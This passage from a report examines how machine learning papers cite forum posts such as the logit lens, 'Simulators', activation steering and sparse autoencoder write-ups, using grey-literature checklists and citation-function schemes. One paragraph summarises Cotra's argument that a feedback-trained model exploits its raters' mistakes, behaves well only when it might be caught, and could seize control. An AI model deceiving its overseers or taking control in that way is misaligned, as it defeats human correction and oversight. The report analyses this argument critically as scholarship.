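| Personal blog | Often only its author | Yes, often without a trace | Up to the author | Reference or footnote with a web address |
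| Software documentation | Developers, and users who report errors | Yes, often with each release | Instructions for use, often with open code | Footnote link, or the paper that introduced the software |

Forum posts are probably better checked than most personal blogs, since strangers read them and can object on the same page. Their advantage over company pages is less clear. Garousi, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research*, say that software companies almost always review a technical report before putting it online. But the reviewers are often colleagues the writer knows, not independent referees. If AI companies work the same way, their reviewers may be more expert than a forum's commenters but less free to object. Outsiders also can't rerun an experiment on a model a company keeps closed. A forum post about a small open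 model, with code attached, may be easier to check than a much longer company paper.

### What software engineers read and what they cite

Software engineering researchers have studied their field's grey literature because most people who know the subject don't write academic papers. Garousi, Felderer and colleagues estimated that the field had about 23 million developers in 2018, compared with at least 4,000 actively publishing researchers. Much of what developers know appears only in blogs, talks and answers on question sites.

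*On the Use of Grey Literature* (Kamei, Wiese and colleagues, 2020) surveyed participants in Brazil's largest software conference in September and October 2019. The researchers put up posters and emailed 250 people, and received 76 valid responses. The questionnaire had 11 questions, eight of them open-ended. Two researchers sorted the open-ended answers separately and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.749, where 1 is perfect agreement).

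Of the 76 respondents, 53 (69.7%) had used grey literature. Of those, 30.2% named community websites such as Stack Overflow and Quora, 28.3% blogs, 26.4% technical reports and similar documents, 15% company websites and 9.4% preprints. Respondents wrote down whatever came to mind, so the low figure for preprints may only mean that many of them don't consider preprints grey literature.

About half of the researchers who used grey literature (27 of 53) avoided citing it in scientific papers. One explained that "the community belittles such references". Citation counts therefore probably understate how much researchers rely on grey literature. The same may be true of forum posts, although these researchers were a convenience sample from another field in one country.

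The respondents judged credibility mainly by who had produced the source. Fifteen of the 53 mentioned renowned authors, 14 mentioned renowned institutions, eight mentioned citation by others and seven mentioned renowned companies. Kamei and colleagues note that nobody described how to assess the content itself. By these standards, a careful post under a pseudonym would have little credibility until somebody well known cited it.

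In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) examined how published software engineering research uses grey literature. They selected 446 secondary studies (studies that review other studies), published from 2011 to 2018, from 20,181 search results. Of these, 126 (28.2%) used grey literature, and 95 used it to answer at least one of their research questions. Only seven of the 126 applied specific criteria to judge its quality.

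The 126 reviews cited 1,246 items of grey literature. Kamei's group could still reach 642 of them (51.5%). Another 295 (23.7%) had access problems, and the reviews gave no web address for the remaining 309 (24.8%). The abstract's figure of 49% for addresses that no longer work includes the items that never had one. Among the 937 items with an address, 31.5% had access problems. A working address can also lead to a text that the author has rewritten since it was cited.

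*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by instructing an AI model in plain language, addresses both problems. It cites an archived snapshot of each blog post, tweet or company page instead of the live page. It also identifies the type of source in the text, such as a blog post or a company's explainer, and flags any substantive empirical claim that rests on a single source without peer review. Authors who cite forum posts could easily do the same.

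When a post also has a paper version, citing both is probably better. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) describes a review team that found the same study in grey and peer-reviewed documents. The team treated the peer-reviewed document as primary and the grey one as a supplement.

### Three tiers and twenty items

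The 2017 guidelines are for "multivocal" reviews, which combine published research with grey literature. They include a ranking adapted from management research, with two dimensions. Expertise is how far a reader can establish the producer's authority and knowledge. Outlet control is how far somebody produces, moderates or edits the content according to explicit and open rules. The guidelines divide outlets into three tiers:

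- First tier, 1 point: books, magazines, theses, government reports and white papers.
- Second tier, 0.5 points: annual reports, news articles, presentations, videos, wiki articles and question sites such as Stack Overflow.
- Third tier, 0 points: blogs, emails and tweets.

A forum post most resembles a blog post, so it falls in the third tier. Company research pages and system cards presumably count as white papers, which belong in the first tier. Preprints are in none of the three tiers, although another table in the guidelines lists them with blogs as grey literature.

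The tier is one of 20 items on a checklist for judging individual sources. The other items cover the producer's authority, the method, objectivity, the date, links to related work, novelty and impact. Each item is worth up to one point, and Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä suggest 10 points as a possible threshold for including a source. They tried the checklist on five sources about automated software testing. Two white papers scored 19 and 16, a YouTube video 15.5, a blog post 13 and a bachelor's thesis 12.

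An invented example shows how an experimental forum post might score. An independent researcher finds that a small, freely available language model stops copying names from earlier in a text when she switches off a few of its components. She concludes that language models in general use such components to copy names. She posts the result on LessWrong under her own name, with the code, a list of limitations and links to earlier papers. She has written several earlier posts on the subject, and this one receives a dozen comments.

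| Checklist item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable publishing organisation | 0 | The forum hosts the post but does not vouch for it |
| Author tied to a reputable organisation | 0 | She works independently |
| Other work in the field | 1 | She has written earlier posts |
| Expertise | 1 | Her earlier posts report similar experiments |
| Clear aim | 1 | The opening gives it |
| Stated method | 1 | She describes each step and links the code |
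| Authoritative references | 1 | She links to earlier papers |
| Clear limits | 1 | She lists them |
| Specific question | 1 | Which components copy names? |
| Particular population or case | 1 | One named model |
| Balanced presentation | 1 | She discusses a rival explanation |
| Objective statements | 1 | She reports measurements |
| No vested interest | 1 | She neither built nor sells the model |
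| Conclusions supported by the data | 0 | One small model cannot support a claim about all models |
| Clear date | 1 | The site shows it |
| Links to related sources | 1 | She discusses earlier work |
| Adds something new | 1 | Nobody had tested these components |
| Strengthens or refutes a position | 1 | The result supports an earlier guess |
| Impact | 1 | A dozen comments |
| Outlet type | 0 | Third tier |
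| **Total** | **16** | **0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1** |

The post passes easily and ties with the weaker of the two white papers. It gets a full point on impact for a dozen comments, which may seem too few, but two links from other websites were enough in the worked example. A stricter rater might also withhold the point for expertise, since the writer's earlier posts weren't refereed either.

More seriously, the post's main conclusion doesn't follow from its data, and the checklist deducts only one point for this, the same as for a missing date. Anyone deciding whether to cite the post for that conclusion should treat this item as a requirement, whatever the total score. The checklist works better for deciding which sources deserve a closer reading.

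It also separates sources less finely than one might expect from 20 items. In the worked example, all five sources got a point on seven items, including those on vested interest and on whether the data support the conclusions, so only the other 13 could affect the ranking.

### Should the outlet count?

Tiers alone would put a careful forum post below any white paper, because the white paper gets the top mark and the post gets zero. But a well-known company could issue a white paper that states no method, references or limits and draws conclusions that go beyond its data. That paper might get points for a reputable publisher, other work in the field, expertise, a clear aim, a specific question, a date and its outlet. Its total would be 7, below the suggested threshold, while the invented post has 16.

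In the worked example, a third-tier blog post scored 13 and a first-tier thesis scored 12, which is a milder reversal. The tiers in the example are also uncertain. Judging by its web address, the blog post is from a company's online magazine, and magazines are in the first tier. The white paper that scored 19 is in a web folder called "presentations". The checklist puts presentations in the second tier, but the copy used for the worked example puts them in the third.

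*A Multi-Year Grey Literature Review on AI-assisted Test Automation* (2024) gives some evidence that documents can have good content without high credibility. Its raters scored content quality and credibility separately over three rounds. They rated content quality high in 145 documents (55.5% of those scored for it), but credibility high in only 41 (about 17%). (The table swaps the headings of the two sets of totals, as adding up the rounds shows.) A filter based on credibility alone would therefore have removed many documents that the same raters thought good, though their judgments don't prove that those documents were right.

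There is still a good case for grading by outlet. It is quick, because a reader can usually identify the kind of source without reading it closely. *Generative AI for Software Architecture* (2025), a review that scored grey sources on an extended version of the checklist and rejected those averaging below 0.5, began with 433 grey results. Few teams can study that many documents in detail. An outlet is also harder to fake than a limitations section, since any author can add one to a post but can't supply an editor with the power to reject it.

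An outlet's checks on what it publishes matter most when readers lack the expertise to judge the content. Garousi, Felderer and colleagues point to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which the panel's use of grey literature caused controversy. The InterAcademy Council, an umbrella body for science academies, later found that parts of the report contained statements based on little evidence. Policymakers who read AI papers are in a similar position to that report's readers and may not notice that a reference leads to an unrefereed post.

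On balance, the outlet deserves some weight, and it affects the checklist score a little more than it seems to. If the invented post appeared on a reputable company's website and the researcher worked there, it would gain points for the publisher, her affiliation and the outlet, for a total of 19. If the company also sold the model she tested, the post would lose the point for vested interest and score 18, still two points more than the original post for the same experiment and the same unsupported conclusion.

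The forums may also belong above the lowest tier. Garousi and colleagues say in their 2019 chapter that the tiers have no sharp boundaries, and that Stack Overflow and Wikipedia can count as second-tier because they have informal controls and other people can improve the content. Forum readers can comment on a post but can't normally correct it, so the forums are weaker on this point. But the Alignment Forum's entry restrictions are a form of outlet control, so half a point seems fair for posts there. That would bring the invented post's total to 16.5.

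### How common preprints and web pages are

It is unclear whether forum posts are a large or small part of the unreviewed work that machine learning papers cite. No study seems to have measured what share of those papers' recent references are preprints or web pages.

The nearest measurement comes from human-computer interaction, where *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (2024) covers papers at CHI, the field's main conference. The average CHI paper cited 0.03 arXiv preprints in 2015 and 4.24 in 2024. One 2024 paper cited 55. That year, 115 papers (10.8%) cited GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Machine learning researchers probably cite arXiv more than CHI papers do, since so many of them post papers there, but the CHI figures don't measure the difference.

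*The Rise of Open Science* gives an older figure for web pages. In its data, 86,705 of 250,739 computer science papers on arXiv from 2011 to 2021 (34.6%) contain links to data, methods or supplementary material. These links can be anywhere in a paper, so the figure is not a share of references.

Two recent studies have better samples, but they measured fabricated references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. The median paper had 39 references, so one forum post would make up 2.6% of a typical list. Arora and colleagues cited three posts among 76 references, which is modest by that standard.

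*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 machine learning and security papers. Its software flagged 2,530 as suspicious, and 490 of those turned out to be websites, blogs, code repositories and other non-academic sources. The software searched the web before flagging a reference and passed any page whose title it found there, so 490 out of 2.2 million (about 0.02%) badly understates the share of references to non-academic sources.

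Even a direct count of references labelled "arXiv preprint" would overstate how much unreviewed work papers cite. According to *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), 66% of sampled computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 later appeared in a journal or at a conference under the same title, and another 11% under a different title. Authors often still cite the preprint after publication, as Arora and colleagues did with three works. Measuring the baseline would therefore require checking whether a reviewed version of each preprint existed when the citing paper came out.

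## The forum posts that papers cite most

Nobody seems to have published a dated count of the papers that cite any one forum post, and Google Scholar and OpenAlex have gaps that would make their totals hard to trust. Nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced the logit lens on LessWrong. A commenter under the post guesses that it is the LessWrong post cited most in academic papers, but gives no figures.

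Searches of arXiv for the logit lens, made for this report in late 2026, found at least ten texts from that year that describe or use it, all named below. Seven credit nostalgebraist by name or link to the post. The post is therefore still in regular use after six years, but its rank is unknown because no comparable searches were made for other posts. The four other posts described here are candidates chosen for what they supplied (a concept, a method, an early result and an argument), and their order is not a ranking.

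Repeated citations of a post are weaker evidence of wide readership when the citing papers share an author. Arora and colleagues cite "Causal scrubbing", and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) also appears to cite it. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, so the two citations may reflect one person's reading.

### How the logit lens works

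A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the state:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

In the largest version of GPT-2, the state has 1,600 numbers and the model has 48 layers. After the last layer, the model normalises the state by shifting and rescaling its numbers to a standard mean and spread. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

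nostalgebraist applied this final step to the states in the middle of the network:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

A researcher runs the model on a text, saves the state after each layer, applies the formula to each saved state and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. This requires no training. Belrose and colleagues point out that using the formula amounts to assuming the remaining layers add zero.

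An invented model with a four-number state and a three-token vocabulary is small enough to work through by hand. The text so far is "The capital of France is". The columns of W_U are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "the", (0, 0, −1, 0) for "Lyon" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "Paris".

| | Hidden state | Normalised state | "the" | "Lyon" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 (67%) | 1 (24%) | 0 (9%) |
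| Last layer | (5, 1, 1, 5) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 (9%) | 1 (24%) | 2 (67%) |

The middle state has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalising it just subtracts 2 from each number. The score for "Paris" is then 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The lens shows that the model's best guess is "the" in the middle and "Paris" at the end.

Some papers write the formula without the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, and *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) both give it as W_U h. Code written from that formula would produce different readings. In the example, the middle scores would be 6 for "the", −1 for "Lyon" and 4 for "Paris", which moves "Paris" from last place to second and raises "the" to 88%. Versions that include the normalisation can also differ. *Emergent Introspection in AI is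 Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses the model's own final normalisation, which usually includes a learned rescaling of each number, whereas nostalgebraist took the states before that rescaling.

### What nostalgebraist found

On GPT-2, the readings usually went from nonsense in the first few layers to shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then to better ones. Given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers gave "oreceptor" and later layers gave "oregressive". The model's final top guess often ranked high halfway through the layers.

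A model could rotate its states at every layer and still compute the same output, but the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the existing state, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

In the original post, nostalgebraist was struck that the input seemed to vanish after the first layer. In the comments, Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as with the output. These comparisons showed a smaller jump after the first layer, and a rare word such as "plasma" stayed fairly visible in later layers when the model would need to copy it. nostalgebraist added these plots to the post, and in May 2021 linked a second notebook that tries the lens on other models.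 Papers still date the post to 2020, regardless of which version they used.

Another commenter said an academic paper had used essentially the same technique, and suggested citing both the paper and the post. A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had fed each hidden layer of BERT, an earlier language model, straight into its output layer and recovered the input sentence. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) nevertheless credits the logit lens as the first to show that language models' hidden states give readable results in this way. The credit is fair for following a next-word prediction through the layers, but Kao, Wu and colleagues had already published the operation itself.

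### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. nostalgebraist found that it worked poorly on the GPT-Neo family, and that keeping the last layer in the calculation helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues later found similar problems with BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half the layers of both, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next one.

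They also found that the lens is systematically biased. Over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model's real output does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy is to translate each state before reading it:

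TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ corrects for layers that encode information differently, and the constants b_ℓ represent what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues train both to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output, and leave the model unchanged. In the invented example, the later layers add (2, −2, 0, 4). If they added this to every state, training would set b to those numbers, and the tuned lens would produce "Paris" from the middle layer.

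The translation has relatively few parameters to learn. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ is a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix with about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues report much lower bias and better predictions on every model family they tested. They also changed the model's states along the directions that most affect the tuned lens's predictions, and found that these directions tend to affect the model's own output more than most others do.

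The two lenses measure slightly different things, however. The logit lens shows how far a state already looks like the final output, while the tuned lens shows what a simple translation can predict from that state. The translation may do some of the computation that the model does in later layers. That is one reason to keep using the logit lens where it works. Another is that it takes a line or two of code and no training.

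### How researchers use it in 2026

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) cites both the logit lens post and the tuned lens paper. It uses the standard logit lens and discusses that choice among its limitations. An author who uses the original method still needs a source for it, so the tuned lens paper has not replaced the post here.

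The lens has also moved well beyond GPT-2 and its next-word guesses:

- For *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), researchers gave models character-counting tasks and used the lens to find where in the network the right answer loses out. They read each layer at two points, before its attention step and before the processing step that follows.
- The introspection study compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at every layer after the point where researchers injected something into the model's states. It adds up variants with different capitals and spacing and, for the Chinese-made model Qwen, the Chinese equivalents.
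- *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the lens to the parts of a model's state that represent an image. Inside the outline of a plate, the readings were uninformative in the early layers and became "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle on. For a hat and a bowl, the right word came top in the earliest layers.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the post through a footnote link, derives a related measure called direct logit attribution. It multiplies W_U by only what one layer has added, instead of by the whole state. In the invented example, the later layers' addition of (2, −2, 0, 4) contributes 6 to the score for "Paris" and nothing to the other two. These figures leave out the normalisation, which divides by the spread of the whole state. When it is included, contributions add up exactly only if that divisor stays fixed.

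The J-lens is a newer alternative. According to *MicroLens* (2026), it uses the average Jacobian from a layer to the top of the network. This is a table of how much, on average, each number in the final state changes when a number in the earlier state changes slightly. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes the J-lens as revealing intermediate ideas that a model uses in multi-step reasoning but leaves out of its answer.

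None of these readings proves that the model uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for teaching interpretability to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never reach the top of the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that the method is correlational. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes. *MicroLens* lets users do this in the same grid that displays the readings. nostalgebraist had already cautioned in 2020 that the lens extracts only some of the information present.

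### Four other candidates

In "Simulators", posted in September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a GPT model trained only to predict text is better seen as a simulator than as an agent with goals, an oracle that answers questions or a tool, which were the usual descriptions at the time. The model can continue a text by any sort of writer, and janus calls the characters it produces simulacra. A model that writes convincing dialogue for a liar is therefore not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. This distinction between model and character is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has had further training to keep playing one character. The late-2023 count of links between LessWrong posts found 128 to "Simulators", but it did not include citations in papers.

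"Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" (May 2023), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, supplied a method. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer, and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes a new text:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". Adding a vector made from "Love" and "Hate" changed the continuation to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The method needs only a pair of prompts and no training. The post also includes vectors that failed, which helps readers judge how far to trust the striking examples.

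The early result is a December 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They made artificial data by mixing features they had chosen, then tested whether an autoencoder could recover those features. With suitable settings it could, but their results on a small language model were much more tentative. They scored how well the recovered features matched the true ones with the average-similarity measure that Korznikov and colleagues partly credit to Sharkey. If the best matches for three true features are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.50, the score is 0.81, which looks fairly good even though the autoencoder has largely missed the third feature.

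In "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover" (July 2022), Ajeya Cotra argues from a hypothetical in which a company trains a very capable model, Alex, by human feedback on a wide range of tasks, with only the obvious safety measures. The people who judge Alex's work make predictable mistakes, so Alex earns higher ratings by exploiting those mistakes than by being honest. Catching Alex some of the time also teaches it to behave well when it might be caught. Once many copies are doing important work and people can no longer easily correct them, Alex could better achieve its goals, whatever they are, by taking control.

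Cotra's conclusion assumes that companies race ahead without better safeguards. Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", posted the same month, disputes the common assumption that training with rewards produces a system that wants reward. Cotra's argument could hold even if Turner is right, because she also considers an Alex with other goals and thinks it would have reason to seize control too. Her argument is more vulnerable to the objection that training might not produce a system that plans so far ahead. Papers that cite the post for the claim in its title are therefore citing a conditional argument about a hypothetical company, not a finding.

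### What these posts have in common

Most of the five posts gave other people a term to use. "Lens" now appears in several names, including the tuned lens, the J-lens, *MicroLens* and *PatchLens*, and "simulator" and "steering vector" are nearly as useful. Cotra's post is the exception. Its title is a 14-word sentence, but it states the post's conclusion, so an author looking for a source for that claim can easily see that the post fits.

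Ease of reuse is more likely to explain why papers cite the methods than why they cite the arguments. nostalgebraist supplied a notebook that readers could run in a browser, and both the logit lens and steering posts used GPT-2, which anyone can download. A commenter later reported that changes in a software library were interfering with the notebook. The problem probably mattered little by then, since a researcher can rebuild the method from its formula.

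This may also help explain why a pseudonymous post is cited so often. Kamei and colleagues' respondents judged sources mainly by who had produced them, whereas nostalgebraist's readers could check the result themselves. But the same explanation doesn't work for janus's post, which contains nothing comparable to rerun.

The lack of an early paper version also mattered, at least for the logit lens. Until the tuned lens paper came out about two and a half years later, anyone who credited nostalgebraist had to cite the post. The interim report was followed sooner by a paper, "Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models" (2023), which Sharkey co-wrote. Both papers in the hand count cite the 2023 paper, but neither cites the report. Authors who want a general source on sparse autoencoders can now cite the paper, and need the report mainly for its artificial data and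 its measure.

All of these explanations are based on posts already known to be influential. Many forum posts have a catchy name, a working notebook and no paper version, and some of them have presumably never been cited in a paper. Finding out which features matter would require drawing posts at random from the same years and recording their features before counting their citations.

### Before and after a paper version

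The steering post is a poor test of whether a paper version takes citations away from the original. Turner and five others released the preprint version, *Activation Addition*, with some added systematic tests, on 20 August 2023, only 14 weeks after the post. Few researchers could have read the post, used the method and finished a paper of their own in that time, so even a careful count would find almost no citations from before the preprint to compare with. The Goodhart taxonomy has the same problem, since its paper version followed after three months.

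Raw totals would mislead, because a growing field can produce more citations to both the post and the preprint. A better measure would be the share of each quarter's steering papers that cite the post, the preprint or both. If the preprint replaced the post, the share citing only the post should fall after August 2023, and should fall fastest among researchers who don't read the forums. Anyone counting would also have to merge citations to different versions of the preprint. Turner revised it four times up to October 2024, so some papers date it to 2023 and others to 2024.

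## What forum citations are used for

One paper may use a forum post's method in an experiment, while another citing the same post only lists it among earlier work. Researchers who study citations have been devising categories for these uses, or citation functions, since the 1960s. But they based the categories on peer-reviewed literature, and the broadest one groups together uses that require very different things of a forum post.

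### How researchers classify citations

*Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens et al., 2018) sorts 1,969 citations from natural language processing papers into six classes.

| Class | What the citing authors do with the source | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Take relevant information about the subject from it | 1,021 |
| Uses | Use its data, method or tool | 365 |
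| Comparison or contrast | Point out a similarity or difference | 344 |
| Motivation | Show why their goal, data or method is needed | 98 |
| Extension | Develop its data or method further | 73 |
| Future | Name it as a possible next step | 68 |

Two trained annotators labelled every citation, and the team then settled the disagreements. Of the 1,969 citations, 1,436 come from 52 randomly chosen papers. Some classes were rare, so the team found the other 533 citations partly by searching for words such as "future". The table therefore overstates how common these classes are.

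The team then trained a program to assign the classes and measured it by macro F1. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the program's labels that are right, recall (R) is the share of the true cases that it finds, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program scored 0.53, well above the 0.09 for labelling everything as background, but still too low to trust the label on any single citation.

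*Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) reduced the scheme to three classes. Its dataset, SciCite, contains 11,020 citations from 6,627 papers in computer science and medicine. Of the citations, 58% are background, 29% method and 13% result comparison. Paid online workers labelled most of the citations, and an expert who relabelled 100 of them agreed with the workers on 86.

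Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who labelled at random in SciCite's proportions would agree 0.58² + 0.29² + 0.13² = 44% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.86 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.75

Even this is probably too favorable, because Cohan and colleagues discarded citations on which the workers disagreed too much. Their program reached a macro F1 of 0.84 on SciCite and 0.68 on the six-class data. The gap is partly due to dataset size, but three broad classes are also easier to tell apart than six. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of such studies, concludes that results from different schemes aren't comparable.

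### Six functions for forum posts

Background is the largest class in both schemes. If a paper cites a forum post for an experimental result, a warning about future AI systems or the meaning of a word, all three would normally count as background. Other schemes separate some of these uses. According to *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), Web of Science has five classes (background, basis, support, differ and discuss), so it distinguishes a source that supports a finding from one that a paper only discusses. *Classification of Research Citations (CRC)* (2015) reproduces an older list that has a single category for using a source's "ideas, definitions, terms".

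The scheme below for forum posts splits "background" into narrower categories and merges "uses" with "extension". Each test distinguishes a function from the one readers are most likely to confuse it with.

| Function | Nearest neighbour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for an idea | Source of a method | Do the authors acknowledge a thought or a prompt from the post without carrying out its procedure? |
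| Source of a method | Evidence for an empirical claim | Do the authors do what the post describes, instead of relying on what its writer found? |
| Evidence for an empirical claim | Argument or threat | Does the support come from something that somebody observed or measured? |
| Argument or threat | Pointer | Does the citing sentence give the post's conclusion? |
| Definition of a term | Credit for an idea | If ordinary words replace the term, does the need for the citation disappear? |
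| Pointer to further discussion | Argument or threat | Could the authors delete the citation without leaving a claim unsupported or a debt unacknowledged? |

Two invented sentences show the difference between citing a post for a threat and citing it as a pointer. "A trained system may hide its goals (Post A)" cites the post for a threat, because it states the conclusion and relies on the post for the reasons. "Post A discusses hidden goals at length" is a pointer, because it only directs readers to the discussion.

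Annotators classify each mention in the text rather than each entry in the reference list, because a paper can cite one post for several purposes. They also need to see the surrounding text. Jurgens and colleagues report that the passage about a citation averages 1.6 sentences, and they showed their annotators some context on both sides of the citation.

The scheme has no class for criticism. Jurgens and colleagues also left out criticism, along with praise, partly because earlier studies had found that negative citations were rare. Negative citations may be more common for forum posts, which are often written to argue one side of a dispute, so a large study should record criticism separately.

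### Citing passages

The classifications below come from a single reading made for this report in October 2026, with no second annotator. The papers were chosen because they cite forum posts or grew out of one, so the results can't show how common each function is. All seven passages in the table come from three papers:

- Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use sparse autoencoders to break a language model's activity into features that people can interpret.
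- Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play, to avoid treating it as a person.
- Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, look for the circuits that make a model refuse harmful requests, starting with models that have had no safety training.

| Paper | Words in the passage | Post | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
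| Cunningham and colleagues | "Building on Sharkey et al." | Interim report on sparse autoencoders | Source of a method |
| Cunningham and colleagues | "It can be shown empirically" | The same report | Evidence |
| Cunningham and colleagues | "motivated this work" | The same report | Credit for an idea |
| Shanahan and colleagues | "a superposition of simulacra" | "Simulators" | Credit for an idea |
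| Shanahan and colleagues | "an infinity of simulacra" | "Simulators" | Definition of a term |
| Shanahan and colleagues | "the panoply of characters" | Cleo Nardo's post on GPT-4 | Argument, possibly evidence |
| Yu and colleagues | "as also shown in prior work" | Probably "Base LLMs refuse too" | Evidence |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one forum post, a report co-written by Sharkey. They train the same kind of autoencoder as the report, cite its experiments as evidence that the method can recover known features, and credit it with prompting their work. Sharkey is also an author of their paper, so this is partly a self-citation.

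These three passages would be hard for a program to classify. Cohan and colleagues improved their classifier by also training it to predict which section a citation appears in, since authors tend to cite methods in the methods section. Here the method citation is in the introduction, and the citation used as evidence is in the methods section. Cohan and colleagues' best program also labelled a sentence that began "Our work is inspired by" as use of a method, when the right answer was motivation, and it could easily make the same mistake with "motivated this work".

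Shanahan and colleagues cite janus's "Simulators" twice, once for a term and once for an idea. In one passage, they describe a language model as able to play endless characters, then repeat the point using the word "simulacra" and cite janus. Only the second version has a citation, so they are crediting janus for the vocabulary. In the other passage, they describe a chatbot as a mixture of many possible characters at once, an unusual view that they would still owe to janus if they replaced "simulacra" with "characters."

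Yu and colleagues cite Kissane and others (2024), probably the Alignment Forum post "Base LLMs refuse too", for the finding that models without safety training already refuse some harmful requests. They introduce their hypothesis with the words "Building on this observation". Cunningham and colleagues use "Building on" for a method, so the phrase alone doesn't show what a citation is used for. In SciCite's scheme, the passage by Yu and colleagues might even be a result comparison, since they also measured the refusals themselves.

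The table has no example of a post cited as a pointer, and readers could dispute its one example of a post cited for an argument. Arora and colleagues' 2026 paper on neurons and circuits has a clearer example of each. They cite Cotra's post for its argument about a threat, as part of their own case for overseeing AI systems. Their citation of "Causal scrubbing" is closest to a pointer, because the post is one of nine works in a list and the other eight would support the point equally well. They cite Gurnee's post as evidence.

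A reference list alone doesn't show what a citation is used for. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists Sharkey's interim report as an Alignment Forum post, but the entry would look the same for any of the three uses that Cunningham and colleagues made of the report.

Some papers draw on a post without citing it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), first released as *Activation Addition*, is the paper version of the steering post, but the reference list in its October 2024 revision contains no forum post. The only credit is in the contributions statement, where one author is credited with writing the main text "based on the earlier post". This is not a forum citation because the statement gives neither a title nor a link, although the paper draws on the post far more than most citing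 papers draw on their sources.

Turner and colleagues cite an unreviewed post on Neel Nanda's website, and the tests apply equally well to those citations. In one passage they use the post as evidence, listing it among works that support the claim that directions inside a model represent high-level concepts. In another they cite it for an argument about how to interpret a result, which explains why success in reading a feature with a simple linear formula suggests that the model represents that feature linearly.

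### A passage that readers could classify differently

Shanahan and colleagues write that the roles a chatbot takes on depend largely on the characters in its training text. They list where such characters appear, including novels, screenplays and biographies, and then cite a March 2023 LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo. In the post's title, Nardo advises anyone who wants to predict GPT-4's output to learn about the world, not about transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-4).

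The post isn't cited as the source of a method, because the paper doesn't use a procedure from it. It isn't cited as the source of a term either, since "panoply" and "characters" are ordinary words. The citation is more than a pointer, because the sentence makes a substantial claim that would otherwise have no source. It could be credit for an idea, but the wording doesn't acknowledge a debt.

That leaves evidence and argument. One reader could classify the citation as evidence because the claim is empirical. Somebody could test it by training two models on texts with different characters and seeing whether the models play different roles. Another reader could reply that an empirical claim can still rest on an argument, and classify the citation as argument because, judging by its title, the post gives advice on how to think about GPT-4 rather than comparing two models.

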